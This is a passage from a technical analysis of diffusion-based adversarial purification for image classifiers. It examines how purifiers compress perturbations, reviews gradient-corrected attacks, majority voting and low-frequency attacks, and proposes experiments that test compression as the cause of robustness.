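For an ideal sampler they are. Kassis and colleagues quote a formula from earlier work for the probability that such a sampler turns an input $x$ into a particular clean image $u$. It is proportional to $p(u)\,e^{-\|u-x\|^2/2v}$, where $p$ is the density of natural images and $v$ is the noise variance. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the log odds between two candidate outputs $u_1$ and $u_2$ by

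$$\frac{(u_1-u_2)^{\top}\delta}{v}.$$

Any part of $\delta$ that is perpendicular to all differences between natural images has no effect on these odds. The rest can have a large effect. At depth 100, if two candidates are a distance of 1 apart on the model's pixel scale, a perturbation of length 0.1 along the line between them multiplies the odds by about 2.4. A perturbation can therefore push even a perfect purifier, which returns only natural images, towards a natural image of the wrong class.

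### How much of a classifier's weakness lies there

Early evidence suggested that little of an adversarial perturbation lies along the data manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset of letters by applying known transformations to 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. They attacked ordinary classifiers and looked for the on-manifold image nearest to each attacked letter. It was almost always the original letter, which means the perturbations left the manifold at nearly a right angle. On-manifold adversarial examples did exist, but were significantly harder to find. Classifiers with fewer test errors also had fewer on-manifold adversarial examples, and Stutz and colleagues concluded that these examples are simply generalisation errors.

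*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) has a similar result for CIFAR-10. Attacks confined to off-manifold directions needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted attacks. On-manifold attacks needed much larger changes, and these were visible, such as recolouring a plane and shortening its wings to make a bird.

An attack that can use any direction will use the easiest ones, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker could do once a purifier removes perturbations in those directions. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) restricted the attack to directions in which the training images of one class vary most or least. The CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 92.14% of clean images and on 5.27% under an attack limited in Euclidean length but not in direction. Its accuracy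 was 12% when the attacker could use only the 500 highest-variance directions, and 22% with only the 500 lowest.

So the high-variance directions alone are enough for a strong attack. But these 500 directions aren't the ones a purifier preserves. At a compression rate of 0.231, at most 164 directions can keep their full length, and the directions in which a whole class varies only roughly approximate those in which a single photograph can vary. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) also found that the top principal components contribute very little to adversarial perturbations and that the middle ones contribute most individually. The two results are compatible, because an attacker who can use every direction may have no reason to use the top ones.

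Xiao and colleagues also studied adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 50.18% accuracy against PGD but only 8.51% against an attack that searched an image generator's outputs. That attack stays near the manifold but doesn't keep the pixel changes small. They say the same weakness appears when they limit the length of the perturbation. But their text gives accuracies of 66.43% for the 1,000 highest-variance directions and 58.74% for the lowest, which would mean the opposite, so they may have swapped the two numbers.

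A linear classifier shows how purification changes the attacker's best choice. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) points out that if every principal component is to influence the output equally, its weight must be inversely proportional to its standard deviation $\sigma$. Low-variance directions then get enormous weights, which an attacker can exploit. Multiplying these weights by the gains of the Gaussian model gives the classifier's sensitivity behind a purifier at depth 100:

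| Standard deviation of the data in the direction | Sensitivity without a purifier | With DDPM | With DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

With DDPM the sensitivity is $\sigma/(\sigma^2+v)$, which peaks where the data and the noise have the same standard deviation, 0.34. The purifier halves the length of a perturbation in that direction, but the perturbation is still more useful to the attacker than one that keeps almost all of its length. With DDIM the sensitivity is $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2+v}$, which doesn't fall at low variance, so the attacker can combine thousands of weakly compressed directions. Real classifiers don't use all directions equally, but the difference is consistent with DDIM's lower fixed-noise robustness.

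### The theorem about steering the purifier

Kassis and colleagues make the most forceful case against diffusion purification, in a paper presented at NeurIPS 2025 and revised in February 2026. They argue that ordinary gradient attacks take control of the purifier. Defenders had assumed that the purifier moves every input onto the natural manifold and that an attacker can only try to evade it.

Let $\tau$ be the sequence of images that the purifier passes through and $u$ the last of them. The attacker wants to maximise the probability of a wrong label:

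$$Q(x)=\int \Pr(\text{wrong label}\mid u)\;p(\tau\mid x)\,d\tau$$

The classifier's verdict on $u$ depends on the input only through $u$, so differentiating with respect to the input gives

$$\nabla_x Q=\int \Pr(\text{wrong label}\mid u)\;\nabla_x\, p(\tau\mid x)\,d\tau.$$

The classifier appears only as a fixed weight, and the attacker changes the probability of each path. Kassis and colleagues then show that averaging gradients over many noise draws, as EOT does, estimates the same quantity. They conclude that the attack effectively targets the score network and makes the purifier generate adversarial images.

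This refutes the picture of the purifier as a fixed filter that an attacker can only evade, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The notation makes the network's weights depend on the input, but the weights never change during an attack. The derivation would also work for a purifier that blurred the image and added noise, or for any other smooth random preprocessing. For a single noise draw, the same gradient can be written as $J_\xi^\top h$, which contains the classifier's gradient $h$ explicitly. Whether the attack targets the purifier or the classifier therefore depends largely on how one writes the derivative.

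The theorem also puts no limit on the gains, so it is compatible with strong compression, weak compression and expansion. It would hold even if every gain were 0.01, in which case the attacker would know exactly which way to push but would achieve almost nothing.

### Correcting the gradients

Kassis and colleagues also wrote software that computes exact gradients, after finding several faults in earlier attacks:

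- Ten to twenty noise draws per step leave the average gradient noisy. In their test on one image, it kept improving up to about 64 draws.
- The rounded time values mentioned earlier produced an error as large as the gradient itself at depth 100.
- Some purifiers pull the image towards the original input at every denoising step, which gives the input a second route to the output. Earlier attacks ignored this route.
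- The code for DiffHammer ran the purifier in fine steps but calculated gradients as though the steps had been coarse.

The third fault explains the largest correction. MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.67%. With the missing gradients restored, the classifier correctly labelled all 128 purified copies for only 2.73% of attacked images, and most of the copies for 25.78%.

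The correction matters less for DiffPure than one might expect. When Kassis and colleagues purified each attacked image once at the end, as most earlier studies had done, robust accuracy was 48.05%. Li and colleagues had already reduced it to 45.83% with exact gradients and a longer attack. Most of the further drop in accuracy came from a change in the test.

### Repeated submission and majority voting

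If a purifier draws new noise each time, the system may label the same image correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If an attacked image has a 5% chance of fooling the system on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 40% after ten attempts and 99.4% after a hundred. Kassis and colleagues consider repeated attempts realistic for services such as spam and phishing filters, where nothing stops someone from submitting an image again.

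Their test purifies several copies of the image at every iteration of the attack and counts the attack as successful as soon as one copy gets a wrong label. As an alternative defence, they propose majority voting, where the system reports the most common label among the copies, so the attack has to fool most of them. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with up to 100 attack iterations.

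| Copies per iteration | All copies must be right | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% |

With ten copies and the same test, DiffHammer's version of the full-gradient attack had left 36.91%, so exact gradients matter here too. Two specialised attacks did even better after Kassis and colleagues corrected their gradients, leaving 15.63% and 10.16%. Kassis and colleagues attribute these differences to random variation, but the larger one is 18 of the 256 images, which is probably too many to be chance.

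The 17.19% figure is hard to interpret without a control. An image can be purified up to 1,000 times during the attack, whereas the clean accuracy of 89.06% comes from one purification per image. If every clean image had an 11% chance of a wrong label on each draw, only 31% would be labeled correctly on all ten of ten draws, even without an attack. Errors probably concentrate on a few difficult images, so the real share should be higher. Running the clean images through the same number of purifications would show how much of the drop the perturbation causes.

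Majority voting largely removes this problem, since occasional errors are outvoted. With 128 copies, it raised clean accuracy to 92.19% but took about 27 seconds of computing per image instead of five. Voting also improves robustness, but only partially. On ImageNet, at 4/255 and with eight copies, it raised one classifier's robust accuracy from 12.11% to 29.69%.

Voting and resubmission change what happens across noise draws but leave each fixed-noise purifier $f_\xi$ and its gains unchanged, so neither test measures compression. The results are evidence about the part of the protection that comes from randomness, and they don't conflict with a compression rate of 0.231.

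### Low-frequency perturbations

The attack that defeats even majority voting is more relevant to compression. Ordinary attacks often change neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways, which produces fine grain. Kassis and colleagues adapted a method for removing image watermarks that changes neighbouring pixels together, so the perturbation varies smoothly across the image and has a low spatial frequency. The attack uses a perceptual similarity score to limit how different the image may look, instead of limiting the change to each pixel value.

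Under majority voting, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 2.73% and 3.13% with two CIFAR-10 classifiers and to zero with all three ImageNet classifiers. Using an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier behind the purifier did no better, with an accuracy of 0.78%.

However, both the shape and the size of the perturbation changed, and the size may matter as much as the shape. Without the usual limit of 8 levels per pixel value, the perturbation can be much longer. For example, a uniform shift of 20 levels has a Euclidean length of 4.3, two and a half times the maximum under that limit. Even if compression acted equally in all directions, it would probably not stop an attack of that size.

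The shape of the perturbation probably matters too. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so natural images vary most in smooth, low-frequency patterns. If these are the high-variance directions in which the purifier compresses least, then the compression account predicts the success of low-frequency perturbations. This is an inference, since Kassis and colleagues did not measure gains. It is consistent with the numbers, since a purifier that kept only the lowest 7 × 7 frequencies in each of the three colour channels would preserve 147 directions and have a compression rate of 0.22.

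Other work on frequency gives mixed support. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* finds that adversarial perturbations do more damage at higher frequencies, and *MANI-Pure* (2025) reports that attacked images match clean ones at low and middle frequencies and diverge at high ones. A purifier that removes fine detail would therefore counter ordinary attacks easily.

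Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, found that purification also works well against perturbations at lower frequencies. They attacked three ImageNet classifiers by altering pixel values and the strength and alignment of frequency components. For two of the classifiers, the distortions were mainly at middle to low frequencies, and purification restored much of the accuracy. But they designed the perturbations against the classifier alone and kept them as short as possible. Such a perturbation may only just cross the decision boundary, so shortening it slightly or shifting the anchor point could be enough to undo it. Kassis and colleagues, in contrast, optimised their low-frequency perturbations through the purifier.

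*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) challenges the inference more directly. It designs perturbations that protect people's photographs from unwanted use by image generators and are meant to survive purification. It strengthens the perturbations' high frequencies, on the grounds that purifiers control these less well. If high-frequency perturbations optimised against the purifier can survive it, the gains can't depend on frequency alone.

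Measuring the compression rate separately for each frequency band would test the inference. One would filter random noise to a single band, scale it to a fixed length, add it to a clean image, and purify the clean and perturbed images with the same noise realisation. The rate should be close to 1 in the lowest bands and close to 0 in the highest. The same procedure could compare the gain along an actual low-frequency attack with the gain along a PGD attack of equal length. Neither measurement needs gradients, except to generate the attacks.

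### Expansion instead of preservation

An attacker can look for directions that the purifier shrinks only a little, but a purifier could also enlarge a perturbation. An ideal denoiser does this between two nearby peaks of the data density, as in the example with data at +1 and −1. The real DDPM purifier has gains above 1 in about 40 directions per image. Liu and Wei think it unlikely that the score field converges for all images.

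Successful attacks keep 0.989 of their length under DDPM, which suggests that the purifier enlarges some components of the perturbation. In the Gaussian model, where no gain exceeds 1, keeping this much length would require nearly the whole perturbation to lie in directions where the data have a standard deviation of about 3 or more. PGD is unlikely to produce such a confined perturbation, because it usually changes all pixel values by similar amounts. If half of the squared length lay in directions that the purifier erases, the other half would need an average gain of 1.4. An overall ratio near 1 can therefore occur when the purifier removes one part of the perturbation and enlarges another.

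If the purifier only preserves perturbations, the classifier never receives a larger one than the attacker supplied. With amplification by a gain of 5, an input perturbation of length 0.2 would be as dangerous as one of length 1 applied directly to the anchor point. Kassis and colleagues describe an attacker steering the purifier, which fits amplification better than preservation, but they measured labels rather than distances.

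To tell the two apart, one could scale a successful attack from zero to full size in ten steps and purify each version with the same noise. If the output moves away from the anchor point in proportion to the input, the Jacobian at the clean image describes the attack well, and its singular values show whether the purifier preserved or enlarged the perturbation. If the output barely moves and then jumps, the purifier has switched from one plausible image to another. Neither the average gain nor the largest gain at the clean image would have predicted the jump, because both describe only that image's immediate neighbourhood.

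## Testing cause by changing the compression

Purifiers that differ in compression usually differ in other ways too, so comparing more of them won't show whether compression causes the protection. For that, someone has to change the compression and leave the rest alone. With the noise fixed, the purifier's output is an anchor point plus whatever remains of the perturbation:

$$f_\xi(x_0+\delta) = a + r(\delta), \qquad a = f_\xi(x_0)$$

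A clean intervention changes the remainder $r$ and keeps the anchor $a$, the noise $\xi$, the classifier and the strength of the attack.

Almost any change to a purifier will shift its robust accuracy a little, so the size of the shift matters. Based on the curve relating compression to robustness, lowering the DDPM rate at depth 100 from 0.231 to 0.195 should raise fixed-noise robust accuracy from about 24% to 38%. A rise of only three points would mean that something other than compression explains most of the relation.

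### What depth and sampler leave uncontrolled

Changing the depth or the sampler moves the anchor point. At depth 100, DDPM leaves an attacked image about 3.6 from the original and DDIM about 2.8, mostly because their anchors lie at different distances. The classifier may tolerate larger perturbations around one anchor than around another. Liu and Wei found that thresholds measured around clean images gave a curve shaped somewhat differently from the purifiers' curve, so location probably matters.

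One could check the sampler comparison with little compute by taking the anchors of all three samplers at depth 100 and attacking the classifier directly around each set, using the same budget of, say, 1.85 levels. Equal accuracies would mean that the samplers leave the classifier with similar margins, which would make their differences in robustness much better evidence for compression.

Liu and Wei's existing predictions come close to this, but they used a different budget for each sampler. As the budget rose from 1.56 to 2.25 levels, predicted accuracy fell from 40.9% to 10.6%, while the curve fitted to DDPM alone fell from 37.6% to 11.4%. The similar slopes suggest that the margins don't differ much.

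### Training the denoiser against attacks

Another way to intervene is to retrain the denoiser. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a diffusion model on perturbations designed to mislead a classifier. They describe the method in *Towards Better Adversarial Purification via Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training*, an earlier version of their paper on randomness.

1. Pick a random step $t$, noise the image to that step, and add a small random perturbation.
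2. Let the denoiser guess the clean image in one step, and pass the guess to a classifier.
3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the perturbation, and add it to the perturbation. Do this five times, with fresh noise each time.
4. Add the finished perturbation to a newly noised copy, and train the denoiser to return the clean image.

A diffusion model expects Gaussian noise, which a raw perturbation doesn't resemble. Liu and colleagues therefore draw an array of Gaussian numbers and rearrange them so that the largest sits where the perturbation is largest, the second largest where it is second largest, and so on. If $\epsilon_\delta$ is the rearranged array, the training input is

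$$x_t' = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;\epsilon + \lambda_t\,\epsilon_\delta\right), \qquad \lambda_t = 0.03\,\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}},$$

with $\lambda_t$ capped at 0.3. Below the cap, the last term equals $0.03\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\delta$. This is the same as adding a perturbation with a standard deviation of about 4 levels to the clean image before noising it. At depth 100 it accounts for less than 1% of the noise variance.

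To first order, the perturbation changes the denoiser's output by the Jacobian times the perturbation, and the training loss penalises that change. Fine-tuning should therefore lower the gain in directions that raise the classifier's loss. It does little to directly lower the gain in the thousands of other directions, so the average compression rate might hardly change.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker doesn't know the noise, including two control experiments.

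| Fine-tuning of the denoiser | DDPM, 100 steps | DDIM, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.27% | 43.16% |
| Ordinary training, no perturbations | 47.27% | 41.41% |
| Perturbations guided by squared distance | 46.97% | 40.92% |
| Perturbations guided by the classifier | 51.46% | 47.85% |

The controls rule out extra training as the explanation and show that the choice of perturbations matters. Guidance by squared distance presumably finds directions in which the denoiser's output moves a lot, whether or not they affect the classifier. If the fine-tuning lowered the gains in those directions, it didn't improve robustness. But Liu and colleagues didn't measure those gains, so the fine-tuning may have failed to lower them.

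The improvement carries over to classifiers that were not used in the fine-tuning. With the DDPM purifier, four other networks gained between 3.0 and 4.1 points, nearly as much as the 4.2 points gained by the classifier used in training. The denoiser evidently learned to suppress something that misleads classifiers in general. Under the repaired version of AutoAttack, the improvement for DDPM was smaller, from 46.88% to 48.63%, which is close to sampling error. DDIM kept its improvement, going from 40.62% to 44.73%.

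Protection improved even though the generated images got worse. The model's FID, a score for generated images where higher is worse, rose from 3.2 to 5.2. A variant trained on ordinary PGD perturbations, without the Gaussian rearrangement, had an FID of 13.6, yet it raised DDIM's robust accuracy at 100 steps from 42.19% to 50.49%.

The result with known noise is the important one for the compression hypothesis. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning made the purifiers significantly more robust in this setting too, but they show it only in a plot. *PurSAMERE*, which uses their results for comparison, reports in a table that fixed-noise robust accuracy rose after fine-tuning from 16.8% to 17.09% for DDPM and from 4.98% to 39.16% for DDIM.

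The two later figures are probably swapped. A gain of 0.29 points is three images out of 1,024, which is hardly significant, and it would be odd for fine-tuning to help DDIM greatly and DDPM barely at all. If they are swapped, DDPM rose to 39.16% and DDIM to 17.09%. DDPM's randomness residual would then have shrunk from about 30 points to 12, meaning the fine-tuned purifier depends much less on hiding its noise. Either way, at least one sampler gained more than 20 points against an attacker who knows the noise.

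Liu and colleagues report no compression rates, but the curve can be used to predict them. With the figures swapped, DDPM's rate would have to fall from 0.256 to 0.191 and DDIM's from 0.331 to 0.255, a drop of about a quarter in each case. Pairs of purifier runs are enough to check this. The factor $\rho$, which describes how much the purifier shrinks the classifier's gradient, is worth measuring at the same time. If both fell by a quarter, the average rate would have passed a hard test. Given how the training works, it seems more likely that $\rho$ would fall a lot and the average rate only a little.

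Fine-tuning also moves the anchor points, because it changes the whole network. This is obvious with only five DDPM denoising steps, where clean accuracy rises from 49.51% to 59.96%. That rise accounts for much of the gain in robust accuracy, from 21.78% to 30.27%. With 100 steps, clean accuracy stays near 86%, so the number of correctly labelled anchors can't explain the gain in robust accuracy. The margins around those anchors may still have widened, which could be tested by attacking the classifier at the old and new anchors.

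### A contraction penalty

One can also penalise the Jacobian directly. Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026), in *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, did this for robot control, where a diffusion model generates the robot's next action from noise, given the current state. They added a term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{denoising}} + w\,\big\|J_\epsilon^{\text{sym}} + \beta I\big\|_F$$

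$J_\epsilon^{\text{sym}}$ is the symmetric part of the noise predictor's Jacobian, $w$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty pulls all the eigenvalues towards −0.1. An alternative penalises only the largest eigenvalue, which it estimates with three to five rounds of power iteration.

On D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot behaviour in simulation, the average score was 65.7, compared with 61.2 for the method they built on. The penalty helped in 11 of 14 tasks, but making it too strong worsened performance. They chose its strength separately for each task by picking the value that performed best, so some of the gain may come from that search. The chosen values ranged from 0.001 to 100.

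The penalty may not have increased contraction. Abyaneh and colleagues derive their condition for time running from data to noise, but sampling runs from noise to data, which turns contraction into expansion. The Jacobian of a DDPM step, also given in their appendix, is $\kappa_t(I-\gamma_t J_\epsilon)$. Lowering the eigenvalues of $J_\epsilon$ makes this Jacobian larger, so the penalty as written should weaken compression. Their plots confirm that a stronger penalty lowers the largest eigenvalue. But in a two-dimensional example, the sampled actions gathered near the centres of their clusters, which looks like contraction. Perhaps the code uses the opposite sign, or the benefit comes from a smoother network.

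Even if the sign were settled, the experiments wouldn't be evidence about adversarial robustness. The penalty applies to sensitivity to the starting noise, but an attacker would tamper with what the robot observes. Abyaneh and colleagues leave sensitivity to the state for future work. In an image purifier, denoising starts from the noised input, so an attack on the image also changes the starting point.

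The penalty that Graikos and colleagues tried on a small ImageNet model would be a better tool for purification. It weakened the model's response to random perturbations and left the ten largest eigenvalues unchanged. A fixed-noise attack on purifiers built with and without this penalty would show how lowering the average response alone affects robustness.

### Two purifiers with a built-in dial

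Some recent purifiers have a setting that probably controls compression, although nobody has measured this. *PurSAMERE*, for example, searches within a fixed distance of the input for an image that a denoiser can reconstruct well after noise is added. The search always uses the same noise samples, so the purifier is deterministic and has no randomness residual.

Suppose the search heads for a fixed target image at distance $\ell$ but has to stop after distance $b$. Two nearby inputs then head for the same target, and the component of their difference perpendicular to the path shrinks by the factor

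$$1-\frac{b}{\ell}.$$

With the target 4 away, a search radius of 2 gives a gain of 0.5 and a radius of 3 gives 0.25. A larger radius should therefore mean stronger compression, and robust accuracy did rise with it:

| Search radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 69.08% |

The trend fits the compression hypothesis, but it has at least two other possible causes. The classifier was trained partly on images purified with a radius of 3, which favours that setting. The attack also computes gradients as though the purifier returned its input unchanged. This approximation gets worse as compression gets stronger, which weakens the attack and could produce the whole trend. Running 200 steps instead of 20 left robust accuracy at 67.9% on 1,000 images, but extra steps don't correct a wrong gradient. The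 comparison with Liu and colleagues' fixed-noise results is also unfair to their purifiers, which were attacked using exact gradients.

*NADD* adds far more noise than DiffPure and then pulls the image back towards the input during denoising. Each step returns a weighted average of the ordinary denoised image and a slightly displaced copy of the input. If the input contains a perturbation, each step therefore adds part of it back.

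When the pull continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero. It rose sharply when the pull stopped at a noise level between 0.4 and 0.6 and the remaining denoising ran without it. This is reasonable evidence that a purifier loses its protection when the perturbation can re-enter the image. It is an imperfect test of compression, because stopping the pull earlier also lowered clean accuracy, and the evaluation used only attacks without access to the noise.

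### A filter with the same compression rate

A simple blur shows that compression on average is not enough. A 5 × 5 averaging filter replaces each pixel value with the mean of the 25 values in the square centered on it. Independent noise partly cancels in the mean, so its standard deviation falls by a factor of $\sqrt{25} = 5$. This gives the filter a compression rate of 0.2, about the same as reverse-only diffusion at depth 100 (0.195).

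The individual gains are easy to calculate if the filter wraps around at the edges of the image. A wave pattern that completes $u$ cycles across 32 pixels and $v$ cycles down them keeps its shape, and its size changes by the factor

$$D(u)\,D(v), \qquad D(u) = \frac{\sin(5\pi u/32)}{5\,\sin(\pi u/32)}, \qquad D(0)=1.$$

A uniform change in brightness is unchanged, and a wave with one cycle across the image keeps 96% of its amplitude. Of the 3,072 directions across the three colour channels, 135 keep more than half their length. About 91% of the gains are below 0.25. Liu and Wei reported more than 90% for the diffusion purifier, so the two look similar on both measures.

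The filter gives no protection if the classifier can undo it. None of the filter's gains is exactly zero on this grid, so the original image can be calculated from the blurred one. If a step that reverses the blur is added between the filter and an undefended classifier with zero robust accuracy, the combined system gives the same labels as the classifier alone, for both clean and attacked images. Its robust accuracy is therefore still zero, whereas the curve gives 36% for a compression rate of 0.2.

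This example is contrived, but training a classifier on blurred images would push it in the same direction, because the classifier has to amplify the detail that the blur weakens. Gu and Rigazio found a real case when they attacked a denoising autoencoder and classifier as one network. A white-box attack on the filter is even easier, because the filter's exact gradient is another blur.

The example is consistent with the threshold account. Reversing the blur makes the classifier extremely sensitive around the blurred image, so its thresholds shrink along with the perturbation. The example shows that a low rate does not protect every classifier that follows.

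The average can mislead even when the classifier is held fixed. If the classifier's gradient at the anchor is a single smooth wave, the filter weakens an attack of limited Euclidean length by only 4%. If the gradient looks like random noise, the same filter weakens it by 80%. The compression rate is 0.2 in both cases, so the rate can't determine the damage.

JPEG compression fails in another way. It converts each block of the image into frequency components and rounds each component to a multiple of some step. Small changes usually vanish in the rounding, so the gain is zero almost everywhere. Suppose the step is 10 and a perturbation raises a component by 2. If the component is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples, there is an 80% chance that its rounded value stays the same and a 20% chance that it jumps by 10. The root-mean-square change is about 4.5, more than twice the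 original perturbation. An attacker who can see the image will push the components that are already close to a jump. A gain of zero at the clean image therefore guarantees very little, although many fine-detail components of real photographs are safer because they lie near zero, far from a jump.

### Proposal: rescale what remains of the perturbation

The most direct test would leave the diffusion purifier as it is and multiply the remainder by a chosen factor $s$:

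$$f_s(x) = a + s\,\big(f_\xi(x)-a\big)$$

This is an experimental tool and couldn't serve as a defence, since computing $a$ requires the clean image. It multiplies the compression rate by $s$ and leaves the anchor, the noise, the classifier and the relative sizes of the gains unchanged. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so rescaling the purifier doesn't by itself make the attack harder to compute.

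The table gives the predictions for DDPM at depth 100 with fixed noise, using the curve fitted to DDPM. For comparison, the last column shows an actual purifier with about the same rate.

| Factor $s$ | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured for another purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.116 | 66–71% | None available |
| 0.84 | 0.195 | 38% | 34.9% (reverse-only, depth 100) |
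| 1.22 | 0.281 | 11% | 10.9% (DDIM, depth 100) |
| 2.00 | 0.462 | under 1% | 0.6% (reverse-only, depth 10) |

Rescaling is certain to have some effect, because at $s=0$ the classifier sees only the anchor, and no attack can succeed on an image it labels correctly there. The more informative test is whether the rescaled DDPM purifier matches the other samplers, as it should if compression accounts for the differences between them. If DDIM is less robust partly because its anchors lie closer to the decision boundary, DDPM with DDIM's rate should do clearly better than 10.9%.

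The experiment would also show whether successful attacks make the purifier's output jump to a different image. If the purifier is nearly linear, halving the remainder has the same effect as halving the attacker's budget, and the two results should agree. If the output jumps instead, half of a large jump may still move it across the decision boundary. Robust accuracy at $s=0.5$ would then fall well short of the prediction, and reducing the attack budget would help more than rescaling the remainder.

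### Proposal: keep the average and change the directions

The second experiment would replace the remainder with a matrix $M$ that the experimenter chooses:

$$f_M(x) = a + M(x-x_0)$$

The diffusion purifier still produces the anchor, but only once per image, and the attack then targets only a matrix and a classifier. A thousand images should take minutes instead of a day. Every version below has a compression rate of 0.231, and the percentages are for DDPM anchors at depth 100.

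| What $M$ does | If only the average rate matters | If the classifier's directions matter |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks every direction to 0.231 | 26% | 26% |
| Keeps 164 random directions, erases the rest | 26% | About 26% |
| Keeps the 164 smoothest patterns | 26% | Lower, if the gradient is partly smooth |
| Keeps 164 directions that include the classifier's gradients | 26% | Near zero |
| Keeps 164 directions perpendicular to those gradients | 26% | Well above 26% |

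Liu and Wei have in effect already run the first version, which shrinks every direction equally. This is the same as attacking the classifier at the anchor with a smaller budget, which is how they got their prediction of 26.0%. The real purifier has the same average compression and gives 23.7%.

The second version would test the mismatch between the attack budget, which limits each pixel value, and the compression rate, which uses Euclidean length. If the classifier's gradient is concentrated on a few pixels, a random projection spreads it out, so the attacker can use more pixels. Accuracy would then be below 26% even though the directions are random. The last two versions require one gradient for each of the nine wrong classes. These gradients also change as the attack moves away from the anchor, so blocking them all at the start may not block the whole attack.

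If the directions turn out to matter, the natural follow-up is to repeat the test on the real purifier. Let $h$ be the classifier's gradient at the anchor, scaled to length 1, and let $u$ be the output direction with the largest gain, which power iteration finds. A reflection swaps the two:

$$H = I - \frac{2\,(h-u)(h-u)^\top}{\|h-u\|^2}, \qquad f_H(x) = a + H\big(f_\xi(x)-a\big)$$

The reflection preserves all lengths, so the purifier keeps its compression rate and all 3,072 of its gains. Accuracy should stay near 23.7% if the average or largest gain determines robustness, but drop almost to zero if the gain along the classifier's gradient does.
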